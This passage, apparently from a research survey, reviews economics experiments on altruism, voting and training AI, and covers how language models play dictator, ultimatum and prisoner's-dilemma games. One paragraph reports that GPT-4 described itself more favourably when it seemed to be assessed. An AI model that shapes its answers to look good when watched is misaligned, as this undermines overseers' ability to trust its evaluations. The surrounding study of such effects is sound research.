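| 30% | 0.2% | 16% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

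The last two rows use the shares that Hauser and colleagues observed, 68% when people chose for themselves and 88% when they voted. They think voting reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did, since the result bound everyone. But a vote usually can't save the pool if most people are greedy. If 45% of people held back, a group of five would save the pool about 41% of the time, because some groups would happen to have a cooperative majority, but an electorate of millions would almost never save it.

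The votes for restraint are better evidence of concern for others than cooperation is in most games. In an ordinary public goods game with a binding vote, even selfish players vote for everyone to pay in, because each player earns more when all pay in than when nobody does. In the game with successive groups, a selfish player gains nothing from restraint, and so votes to take 20 units.

However, this concern didn't need to be strong. A player whose vote decides the result gives up 10 units and costs the other four members 10 units each, but later groups can then expect to receive 200 units in total if they are equally restrained. Other people therefore gain a net 160 units, at a cost to the voter of about 6 cents per dollar. Even the moderately altruistic students in Zurich, who would pay up to 15 cents to get a stranger a dollar, would probably accept that price.

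Restraint became less common when it required people to give up more. In some versions, the group could take only 40 or 30 units, rather than 50, without emptying the pool. Each 10-unit reduction in this limit lowered the chance that a pool survived by about 15 percentage points. Pools still survived much more often with voting under these stricter limits than with individual choice under the 50-unit limit.

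The vote also worked well only when it bound everyone. In one version, three members of each group followed their own median vote while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues then used the players' decisions to simulate longer games. After 15 groups, 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three members. If a public vote committed one company's AI to leave resources for future people, but rival AIs could take whatever it left, the vote might achieve very little.

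### Training an AI to win votes

Hauser's players voted on a single number. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had an AI design a whole scheme for dividing money and then let people vote on it (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

The game was a four-player version of the public goods game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Everyone chose how many coins to keep and how many to pay into a fund that grew by 60%. A redistribution scheme then divided the fund. The researchers compared the AI's scheme mainly with three others, which they named after political philosophies.

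The table shows how each rival would divide the fund if one rich player had 10 coins and paid in 5, and three poor players had 4 coins each and paid in all 4. The fund would then hold 27.2 coins.

| Scheme | How it divides the fund | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By coins paid in | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each paid in | 8.9 | 7.8 |

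Each scheme has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who pay in nothing, and contributions fell over time under that scheme. The libertarian scheme encourages everyone to pay in but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian scheme helps the poor players most, but under it the rich player would do better by paying in nothing and keeping all 10 coins. In the experiment, poor players learned to contribute more under this scheme, but rich players did not.

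To design a better scheme, the researchers first trained neural networks to act as virtual players, imitating the contributions of about 4,000 earlier players. In pilot games, people's votes had depended most on how much a scheme paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the researchers made each virtual player tend to vote for whichever scheme paid it more on that measure. A reinforcement learning system then tried ways of dividing the fund in simulated games, adjusting its scheme to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian one, the strongest rival. The researchers tested the result with new human players, used those players' choices to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

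In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's scheme and ten under a rival scheme, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's scheme won 66% of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 61% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When the poor players had only 2 or 4 coins, it got 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian scheme, not clearly different from a tie. It also won 63% against human referees, who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

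The winning scheme paid people mainly according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, as the liberal egalitarian scheme does, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of theirs. It therefore reduced inequality while punishing free riders.

This result did not require much kindness from the voters. The best predictor of a player's vote was which scheme they expected to do better under, though opinions about fairness also played a part. The AI learned to satisfy mostly self-interested voters, and its scheme was fair largely because most of those voters started out poor.

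The three poor players could outvote the rich one, but they couldn't profit by taking everything from that player, who could withhold most of the money. Koster and colleagues showed this by training a second AI on virtual players that tried to maximise their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this AI's scheme paid the poor players and gave little to the rich one. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, the first AI's scheme won 57% of the votes against the second's.

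A poor minority would have much less power. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and one has 2. If everyone pays in everything, the poor player accounts for 3.2 of the fund's 51.2 coins, or about 6%. A scheme designed to win votes could give this player nothing, and the fund would shrink very little if they stopped contributing. In the final experiments, either the poor outnumbered the rich or everyone started equal, so Koster and colleagues didn't test this case. They acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest that designers could add protections for particular groups to the AI's objective.

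Later work has replaced votes with other objectives. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings from a shared resource. It found a policy that redistributed money, produced a large surplus and gave players roughly equal gains. The researchers studied this policy and used what they learned to design a simpler one that they could explain. The simpler policy performed about as well and was more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks of overlapping resource pools, but in simulations without human players.

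### When a vote hardly matters

In a large electorate, one person's vote has low pivotality, meaning it almost never changes the outcome. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* that this can make people vote more ethically.

Suppose a voter would gain G dollars if the selfish option won and gets satisfaction worth E dollars from voting for the ethical one, whatever the outcome. If p is the probability that this vote decides the result, the voter chooses the ethical option when:

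E > p · G

Suppose the selfish option would gain someone $10 (G), and voting ethically is worth 50 cents to them (E). If they decide alone, their vote is certain to determine the outcome (p = 1), so they choose the selfish option. In a group of 101 whose other members are equally likely to vote either way, p is about 8%, so an ethical vote costs 80 cents on average and they still choose the selfish option. With 10,001 voters, the average cost falls to about 8 cents, so they vote ethically even though their concern for others hasn't changed.

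Feddersen and colleagues add that when people can abstain, those who get the most satisfaction from voting ethically make up a growing share of voters. Their experiment supported the theory, but others have had mixed results. Among 574 Swedish students who could keep about $7.50 or donate it for measles vaccines, 21% kept the money whether they decided alone or by majority vote in groups of 49. In an Austrian experiment, students could earn more or buy more carbon offsets. When the difference in pay was small, groups of 11 voted less selfishly than groups of three. The larger groups were no longer less selfish when students had to click a button to learn which option was better for the climate, because many chose not to find out.

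People can also behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), people could earn money by agreeing to the killing of a mouse. More people agreed when they were in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one person agreed, than when each decided about one mouse. If each of the other seven has a 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all refuse is about 8%. A person who refuses therefore loses the money for certain but probably saves no mice. In an election, by contrast, a selfish voter gets the money only if the selfish option wins, so a selfish vote is less profitable when it is unlikely to decide the outcome.

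The number of votes needed also seems to matter. In *Moral Transgressions by Groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2020), groups of three voted on whether to do something immoral. People voted for it more often when the rule required more votes, even when their own vote was decisive. One possible reason is that people feel less guilty when others share the blame.

Makers who want to bring out people's ethical side should therefore have them vote on a common rule and show them clearly whom it would affect. But the makers might overestimate how much people are willing to give up. A traveller who voted for even splits because the vote was almost free would lose $50 each time an agent like Ruth's applied the rule to a $100 credit. That traveller might switch to a more selfish agent.

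### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies have begun asking the public how their models should behave. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about making AI safe, and OpenAI had agreed to consider the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project involving Anthropic, turned public input from an online discussion platform into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it.

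Such views may not be stable. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* says that many of the funded teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. A company that consulted the public only once could train its AI on opinions that people soon dropped.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. This is only rough evidence that people agree with the document, because the AI had to interpret vague rules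 and had already been trained on data about human preferences.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its staff made the final decisions, weighing public preferences against safety policy, practical limits and risks such as mass political manipulation.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the reasons behind these preferences as about 15,000 criteria for good and bad replies. In one prompt, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The highest-rated criteria included warning of the legal penalties, challenging the stereotype and not encouraging men-only job advertisements. The respondents therefore wanted the AI to protect job applicants outside the conversation, even though this meant refusing the user's request.

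The researchers also produced a shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. They warn that it often reflects the biases of respondents' dominant perspectives. In a follow-up study, both versions predicted an individual's choice between two replies slightly over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A model trained on either version would probably please the average respondent more reliably than it would please any particular person.

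The respondents had very little to lose, since they judged replies to invented users and did not have to give up money or useful help themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that respondents judged each issue in isolation, for example rating erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. They may still have answered sincerely, and people without a personal stake can be fairer judges. But their answers don't show whether they would accept a worse deal to protect someone else.

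Companies could test this, for example, by asking customers to choose between a travel agent that keeps every credit it can and one that shares with strangers, then applying each customer's choice to their own account for a year. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback, and an experiment like this would show how much of people's stated concern for others remains when they have to pay for it.

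### When most voters gain from harm

In Hauser's game, every voter would have earned more by emptying the pool, but most voted against it. So votes can protect outsiders even when doing so lowers every voter's earnings. However, each player gave up only about 50 cents, the people they protected were much like themselves, and the rules made it obvious what would happen if the group took too much.

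The same voting rule did not reduce the average amount people took from a charity. In another online experiment, each member of a group of five could take up to £1.50 from a donation to a potentially lifesaving cause. People took 86p on average under a median vote, compared with 84p when they decided alone. These groups faced no limit beyond which all the benefit was lost, and taking a little more from a charity may have seemed less serious than leaving the next group with nothing.

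A vote can also stop a generous minority from doing good. In the German hen experiment, at least 37% of the participants would have paid the full cost of organic farming themselves. If each person decided separately, at least that share of the hens would have better lives, but if an AI applied the majority's answer to every hen, probably none would.

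## What happens when people's game choices train an AI

People who vote on how an AI should behave know they are setting a rule, but AI systems also learn from what people do for other reasons, such as shopping or dividing money. A few researchers have told people playing economic games that their choices would train an AI. This made some players fairer and others more selfish, depending partly on how much influence they had over the AI and whether its decisions might later affect them.

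### Training an algorithm alone or with others

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tests whether people become less generous when an AI learns from many people at once. The experiment ran online in 2020 with students in Frankfurt. Every student first did the same five tedious tasks, so nobody had a better claim to the money. The researchers then paired the students at random and made one student in each pair the dictator.

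Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of paying the pair. In one, the dictator could take €9.80 and leave the other student €1.70, or take €7.60 and leave €4.90. The two students' interests conflicted in this way in 18 of the 30 choices. The researchers picked one of the 30 at random and paid both students accordingly. An algorithm then learned from the choices, predicted which of two options the dictator hadn't seen they would pick, and made that 31st choice for them. This choice was also paid out, and provided about half of each student's earnings. The dictators knew all this before they started.

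The algorithm was a random forest, a standard method that builds many small decision trees from random parts of the data and outputs the option most of them predict. It correctly predicted about 84% of the choices the researchers had held back for testing.

The four groups differed in whose choices trained the algorithm. The guilt figures measure how much weight the dictators put on the other student's money when the dictators were ahead. They come from the model Bruhin and colleagues used in Zurich.

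| Who trained the algorithm | Number of dictators | Selfish choices when interests conflicted | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | 34 | 66% | 0.39 |
| The dictator and 99 earlier dictators | 29 | 80% | 0.25 |
| The dictator and one earlier dictator | 34 | 80% | 0.25 |
| The dictator alone, but for another pair | 30 | 69% | 0.38 |

People were more selfish when others helped to train the algorithm. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that this was because they felt less responsible for the result. Sharing the training with one other person seems to have weakened that feeling as much as sharing it with 99. Dictators who shared the training also had less control over their own payment from the 31st choice, but taking more beforehand to make up for this doesn't seem to explain the difference. The dictators in the last group had no control over that payment, because someone else's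 choices determined it, and they were about as generous as those who trained an algorithm for themselves.

These groups were small, so although the difference between 66% and 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, the true difference could easily be much smaller or larger than 14 percentage points. Economics students, who tended to be more selfish, were also less common in the first group. Across all 30 choices, dictators who shared the training with 99 others were 9 points more selfish than those who trained alone. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and studies, this fell to 6.5 points and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The results were similar whether people trained their own algorithm or another pair's, but with groups of this size, a real difference of ten points could go undetected.

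The fall in guilt would matter a great deal to a stranger. Suppose the airline doubles any credit that goes to the sleeping passenger, and Ruth's agent maximises a formula fitted to one of these groups. If the formula's guilt value is 0.39, the agent gives when each dollar Ruth gives up brings the stranger more than about $1.54. Here each dollar brings $2, so the agent gives up $33.33 and both passengers end up with $66.67. If the value is 0.25, each dollar would have to bring more than about $3, so the agent keeps the whole $100 for Ruth.

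Pooling could make an AI more selfish in a second way. If 80 of 100 dictators choose the selfish option in some situation, an algorithm that learns from all of them and picks the most likely choice will be selfish every time. If each person trained a separate algorithm instead, about 20 of the 100 would choose the generous option. Klockmann and colleagues report only the dictators' choices, not whether the pooled algorithm was more selfish than the individual ones, but the effect follows from how such algorithms work.

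### Why votes and paid choices differ

Feddersen and colleagues argued that people with little influence over an election may vote more ethically, but people with little influence over the algorithm in the Frankfurt experiment chose more selfishly. Both can be true, because having little influence reduces what a voter can expect to lose by voting ethically, but a generous giver still gives up the same amount.

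Someone acts generously when:

R > C

R is the satisfaction people get from doing the right thing, and C is the money they expect to lose by doing it. For a voter, C is p · G, where p is the chance of casting the deciding vote and G is the selfish gain, so C shrinks as the electorate grows. A dictator who gives up G loses all of it, no matter how many other people train the algorithm. Sharing the training mainly reduces R, because the dictator feels less responsible for what the algorithm does.

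Suppose Anna would gain $10 by being selfish. Doing the right thing is worth $12 to her when she alone is responsible and $6 when she is one of about a hundred people. She therefore gives up the $10 if she alone trains an algorithm for another pair, but keeps it if 99 others train it with her. In the earlier example of an election with 101 voters, voting ethically is also worth $6 to her, but it costs her only about 80 cents on average, so she does it.

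People offered money to agree to the killing of a mouse were in a similar position to the dictators, since anyone who refused lost the money for certain. Klockmann and colleagues didn't hold a vote, so the contrast with elections rests on separate experiments with different people and stakes. The evidence that large electorates vote more ethically is also mixed.

Everyday data mostly resembles the paid choices. An AI that learned from millions of people's purchases could therefore infer that people care little about hens, even if many of them would vote for better farms.

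### When people might end up on the other side

People might choose more fairly if they knew their choices would affect others in the future. The companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), tested this by comparing the 34 dictators who had trained an algorithm alone with four new groups. In three of these groups, the dictators' choices would also help train an algorithm that decided for a future pair of players.

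| What the dictator knew about the algorithm's choices | Number of dictators | Selfish choices when interests conflicted | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| They affect only the dictator's own pair | 34 | 66% | 0.39 |
| They also affect a future pair | 34 | 68% | 0.34 |
| They also affect a future pair, and the dictator gets a bonus of half the future dictator's payment | 30 | 73% | 0.34 |
| As above, but with a 50% chance that the bonus is half the future recipient's payment instead | 31 | 48% | 0.51 |
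| They affect only the dictator's own pair, with a 50% chance that the two swap payments | 32 | 58% | 0.49 |

Simply telling dictators about the future pair made no significant difference, and neither did giving them a share of the future dictator's payment. But when they might get a share of the future recipient's payment instead, selfish choices fell from 73% to 48%. This drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

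Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fairer rules when they don't know which position they will occupy. Self-interest must explain part of the change, since the dictators now had a stake in how the algorithm treated recipients. But that stake was only about 10% of their expected earnings, and the researchers calculated that it would lead a selfish person to put a weight of about 0.1 on the recipient's money. The weight dictators actually put on it rose by 0.16 when they were ahead and by 0.29 when they were behind, so they seem to have become more generous than self-interest required.

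They also took longer over each choice, about 14 seconds on average compared with 10 for those who were sure to get a share of the future dictator's payment. They may have been thinking about the situation from both sides. They may instead have worried too much about a bad outcome and been protecting themselves against it, but Klockmann and colleagues consider this less likely.

The possibility of swapping payments within the dictator's own pair had a weaker effect: selfish choices fell from 66% to 58%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between this group and the one that faced both a future pair and an uncertain position was mostly no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is unclear how much the future pair added to the effect of uncertainty.

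If travellers knew that an agent trained on their choices might one day divide a credit when they were the ones asleep, they might train it to share more. This could help people who expect to change places. It does much less for outsiders, such as hens or the villagers downstream of the farmers who control the sluice gate, because the people making the choices don't expect to end up in their position.

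### The case for explicit rules

Klockmann and colleagues conclude from both studies that the makers of an AI should give it explicit ethical rules instead of aggregating people's choices. Even people who trained an algorithm by themselves took the selfish option about two thirds of the time when interests conflicted. People were more selfish when they shared the training with others, and knowing that the training would affect future players didn't make them more generous.

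The most persuasive part of this argument is that the students' apparent concern for others depended on how the researchers used their choices. Makers building a target from people's preferences would have to decide whether to set guilt at 0.39 or 0.25, and the choices themselves don't show which is right. An explicit rule, such as requiring agents to split unexpected credits evenly, wouldn't change with the number of people who supplied the data.

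But the makers still need a way to choose the rule. Klockmann and colleagues acknowledge that this would require a consensus, and ask how citizens could take part without the loss of responsibility that made the students more selfish. A vote on the rule might work, because each vote would be unlikely to decide the outcome, so voters would expect to give up less by being generous. The makers could also let each person train their own agent, so that people still feel responsible. However, if the makers then pooled the data from these agents, they would have to tell people, who would again have an excuse to be selfish.

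Klockmann and colleagues also suggest reminding people that the AI learns from every choice they make. That would be easy to try, but giving people information about the future pair didn't work, which is a reason to doubt that reminders alone would do much.

### Refusing unfair offers to teach an AI

All the Frankfurt students knew they were training an algorithm, so their choices can't show how people behave otherwise. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, included a group who knew nothing about any training. The researchers recruited people online to play the ultimatum game as responders. Each person received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told some participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

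Among the 213 people in the first experiment, those who were training an AI refused more offers of $3 or less. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them real money, but at most 15 cents.

They might have done this to get better offers from the AI later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore included a group who knew that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused them significantly more often than people who weren't training an AI. This matches the Frankfurt finding that people choose similarly whether they train an algorithm for themselves or for others.

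*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same result in a larger set of five experiments, and the change in behaviour lasted. When participants came back and were told that their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still refused more unfair offers. If training changes people's habits, later data from the same people will differ too, even when they know that no AI is learning from it.

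These results don't show that people became kinder. Refusing an unfair offer leaves both players with less, and an AI that copied the refusals would give up its owner's money to punish someone else. An AI that made offers might learn to offer more, but only because people refuse low offers. It might still give nothing in a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse.

### Whether people mean to teach fairness

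Treiman and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People may have trained the AI to be fair to others hoping that others would do the same for them. They may also have cared less about the money because the sums were small. The villagers in India refused unfair offers less often when the stakes were high. Nobody told the participants how the AI would learn, so they had to guess how a refusal would affect its training.

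Another possible explanation is that some people training the AI refused unfair offers because they felt watched. They saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, while the others didn't. But experiments suggest that merely feeling watched has only a small effect.

*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU, quotes Kool as saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences." Telling them they were training an AI may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

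Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by changing the AI's role so that it learned to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to it. Suppose Anna is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 now and the AI learns to accept low offers, so she may be able to keep $8 when she later makes it an offer. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and may have to offer the AI more later. Accepting is better for her both now and later, but participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on careful calculation when they train an AI.

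If that is right, training brings out people's sense of fairness without making them think about what the AI will do with it. This may still produce good results when the situation calls for fairness. But that sense of fairness includes the anger that makes people pay to punish others, and an AI could learn that too.

Most users may not notice that they are training an AI. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to let their choices train an AI and could read about how it would use them. Most agreed, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it refused more unfair offers. People who choose to read such notices may already care more about fairness, so reading may not explain the whole difference. In a second experiment, participants spent about as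 much time reading longer explanations as short ones, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount.

An AI company that relied on a consent form would therefore get mixed data. A small group of users would try to set a good example, or at least act as if they were trying to, and the rest would behave as usual. If the company treated all the data alike, the AI would mostly learn from people who hadn't thought about training it.

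### An AI that learns how much a group shares

The ultimatum and dictator experiments show what people do when they train an AI, and Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, also looked at what an AI learned from watching people. In their study, 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Each player had a minute to make as many onion soups as possible. Another cook had to walk further for onions, and the players didn't know this cook was a computer program. They could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time they could have spent on their own soups.

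In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions on average for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but sharing varied much more within each group than between them. The groups also differed in other ways, including gender (78% of the White players were women, compared with 52% of the Latino players). Players shared more after the other cook had helped them in an earlier round, which is another reason not to treat a group's average as fixed.

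The researchers then trained one AI on each group's play using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a set of rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the AI trained on the White players learned to value an onion in the other cook's hands at 0.08, while the one trained on the Latino players valued it at 0.27. In six new kitchen layouts, the second AI still put more value on sharing than the first, without further training.

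Oliveira and colleagues also gave the AIs a different task, in which each could donate money to a poorer player or keep it. The AI trained on the Latino players donated more often. This suggests that an AI can learn a group's typical level of altruism in one situation and apply it in another, as people who want to aim an AI at typical human preferences would hope.

But the researchers, not the AIs, made the connection between onions and money, by replacing "the other cook has an onion" with "the other player has money" by hand. They didn't ask people from the two groups to make the same donation choices, so nobody knows whether the AIs were still typical of the people they had learned from. The players also lost only points when they shared, because their pay didn't depend on how many soups they made. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an AI that learns from a group in this way could pick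 up the group's prejudices as well as its generosity.

What an AI does with the learned weights also depends on how the researchers turn the task into rewards. In the donation task, an AI scored 1 for having any money, and 0.08 or 0.27 if the other player had any. Any amount above zero counted the same. If Ruth's agent used these rewards to divide its $100, it would have no preference between keeping $99 and keeping $1, because every split that left both passengers with something would score the same. If its makers instead applied the two weights to every dollar, it would keep all $100.

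## How language models trained on human ratings play the same games

Developers trained most of today's chatbots partly on pooled human ratings, so how these models play economic games is a test of what such pooling produces. In the dictator game, most models give away about half the money, while people give a little over a quarter on average. If ratings passed on the trade-offs people make, the models would play much as people do.

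### Close to an even split

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly downloadable models from five developers. Most offered close to half the sum. When the researchers fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to these choices, they estimated that the models had a stronger aversion to unequal outcomes than people usually do.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from eight companies on ten neutral wordings of the task, ten times each. Most models tended towards an even split, whatever the sum or currency. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away more than half, while Qwen 2.5 was more likely than the others to favour itself.

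Two other studies report exact averages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, split 100 units of money with an anonymous recipient. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o divide 100 tokens, each worth a tenth of a cent, on behalf of a busy user. They also had 300 Americans make the same choice for themselves.

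| Who decided | Instruction | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| People in Engel's meta-analysis | Varied | 28% |
| People in the experiment by He and colleagues | Choose for yourself | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Choose for a user | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No persona | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Act as a generous person | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Act as a selfish person | 22% |

Even when told to be selfish, Llama gave nearly as much as ordinary people do.

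Models aren't more generous on every measure. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), people and models each held a bundle of goods, learned how others valued theirs, and could swap. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped the other person at their own expense, but most models never did. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people put an average weight of 0.34 on a partner, compared with 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B. The model played characters with different attitudes to risk, and its weight ranged from 0 to 0.39 depending on which characters the researchers paired, even though the character descriptions were about risk, not kindness. Models may therefore split money evenly because they apply a rule to that kind of problem, which would make even splits a poor sign of how much they would give up elsewhere.

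Most of the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play differently.

### What changes the result

Companies usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation starts. Einwiller and colleagues found that short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to how generous models were. The longer prompt that DeepSeek uses for its chatbot made several companies' models clearly more generous, while Anthropic's prompt for Claude had no significant effect. If Ruth's airline agent ran on one of these models, a system prompt she had never seen could change how much of her credit the agent gave away.

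Small changes in wording can matter too. Gemini gave away far more when the researchers wrote the unit as "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". When Cook and colleagues presented the same division as a currency exchange, which hid that another person would gain or lose, the models kept more for themselves.

The size of the sum has less consistent effects. GPT-4o gave 49% of 100 tokens and 48% of both 200 and 300. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a slightly smaller share of larger sums. All the models' sums were imaginary, so these results don't show what an agent would do with a large amount of real money.

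How much people and models give can depend heavily on who the recipient is. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models and people could share 30 cents with a "Person X", who had either used statistics about social groups to judge two individuals differently or judged them equally. The median person gave nothing in the first case and 15 cents in the second, but individuals varied a lot, and eight people gave all 30 cents. Claude gave 0 every time in the first case and 15 cents every time in the second. It matched the median but not the variation, as an agent that copies the most common choice would. In the first case, Person X would therefore get something from some people but nothing from any copy of Claude.

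BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) describes ultimatum games in which some models offered considerably more than half of the total, which the researchers call an altruistic mode. Models gave up more when the other player was human than when it was an AI.

Finally, a model can play for itself or for a user. In dictator games this seems to make little difference, since GPT-4o gave about half of a user's tokens. Results differed more in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, told GPT-4o that it was a participant in an experiment. When it moved first in a version where players take turns, it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o choose for a user in a single-move version, it cooperated only 10% of the time, compared with 57% for people.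 But cooperation also achieved less in the second experiment, where two players who cooperated each earned only 10 tokens more than two who didn't. The role may explain some of the gap, but measuring how much would require an experiment that changes only the role.

### Why ratings might make models generous

Unlike players who give away their own money in a dictator game, people who rate a model's answers lose nothing by preferring a generous one. Even a person who would keep all the money can prefer the reply that shares it, because it sounds more decent. The model has no use for money, so nothing in its own situation gives it a reason to keep any.

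Training can then strengthen the raters' preference. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result is:

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

P₀(y) is how likely the original model was to give reply y, r(y) is the reply's reward, and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model copied people who keep everything two thirds of the time and split evenly the rest. If 80% of raters prefer the even split, its reward is higher than that of keeping everything by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With τ at 0.5, the odds of an even split rise sixteenfold, from 1:2 to 8:1. The trained model therefore splits evenly 89% of the time, up from a third, even though a fifth of raters prefer keeping everything.

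Cook and colleagues suggest that models may give up a better payoff for an answer that seems more socially desirable. They cite a study in which GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when the context implied that someone was assessing it. People do something similar in surveys.

But OpenAI has asked raters to judge how well a reply serves the user, so ratings wouldn't obviously make an agent generous with a user's money. Perhaps raters rarely see conflicts between users and strangers, so the model applies what it learned from general questions about fairness.

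### Other explanations

The models might have learned to share before anyone rated them, from text in which people praise fairness more often than they report keeping money from strangers. Company guidelines might also favour fairness. Or the models might recognise a famous experiment and give an answer associated with it.

Models' choices depend partly on recognizing the game. Cook and colleagues found that recent models' written reasoning often referred to known results from economics. Recognition could also explain why models kept more when the task looked like a currency exchange, but so could the raters' influence, since a currency exchange gives a model less reason to think about fairness. A model that recalled the textbook answer for a selfish player would give nothing, and one that recalled the average human result would give 28%, so neither explains why models so often give half.

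Zhang and colleagues examined Llama's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found features whose activity differed between the generous and selfish personas. When they gave one group of these features in the generous persona the values they had in the selfish one, average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to a similar number of features chosen at random from the others they had found lowered it by only 0.6 points.

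They also built a single adjustment from these differences and applied it in other games. In a trust game, Llama normally invested 16% of its money with the other player. It invested 43% when adjusted to be more generous and 3% when adjusted the opposite way. The adjustment made almost no difference to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers. This is good evidence that Llama's generosity is more than a memorised answer to the dictator game, but it doesn't show whether the generosity came from training on ratings or on ordinary text.

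The results for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini complicate every explanation. OpenAI had optimised these models for science, mathematics and coding. When Lu and colleagues gave them the same games as GPT-4o, they accepted offers in the ultimatum game but otherwise almost never cooperated. They come from the same company as GPT-4o and presumably learned from much of the same kind of text, so neither text nor company policy guarantees generosity. Further training can apparently remove generosity, or at least stop it from affecting choices in these games.

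The best test would be to have one model play the same games before and after its developers train it on ratings. Without that comparison, the most plausible reading is that models learn, from both text and ratings, what people say is fair more than what people do when fairness costs them money.

### What people think a model should offer

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured what people consider fair when a model decides for someone. They asked 1,153 British adults to rate all eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. About half rated a person's choices, and the rest rated those of a model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so they had a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate.

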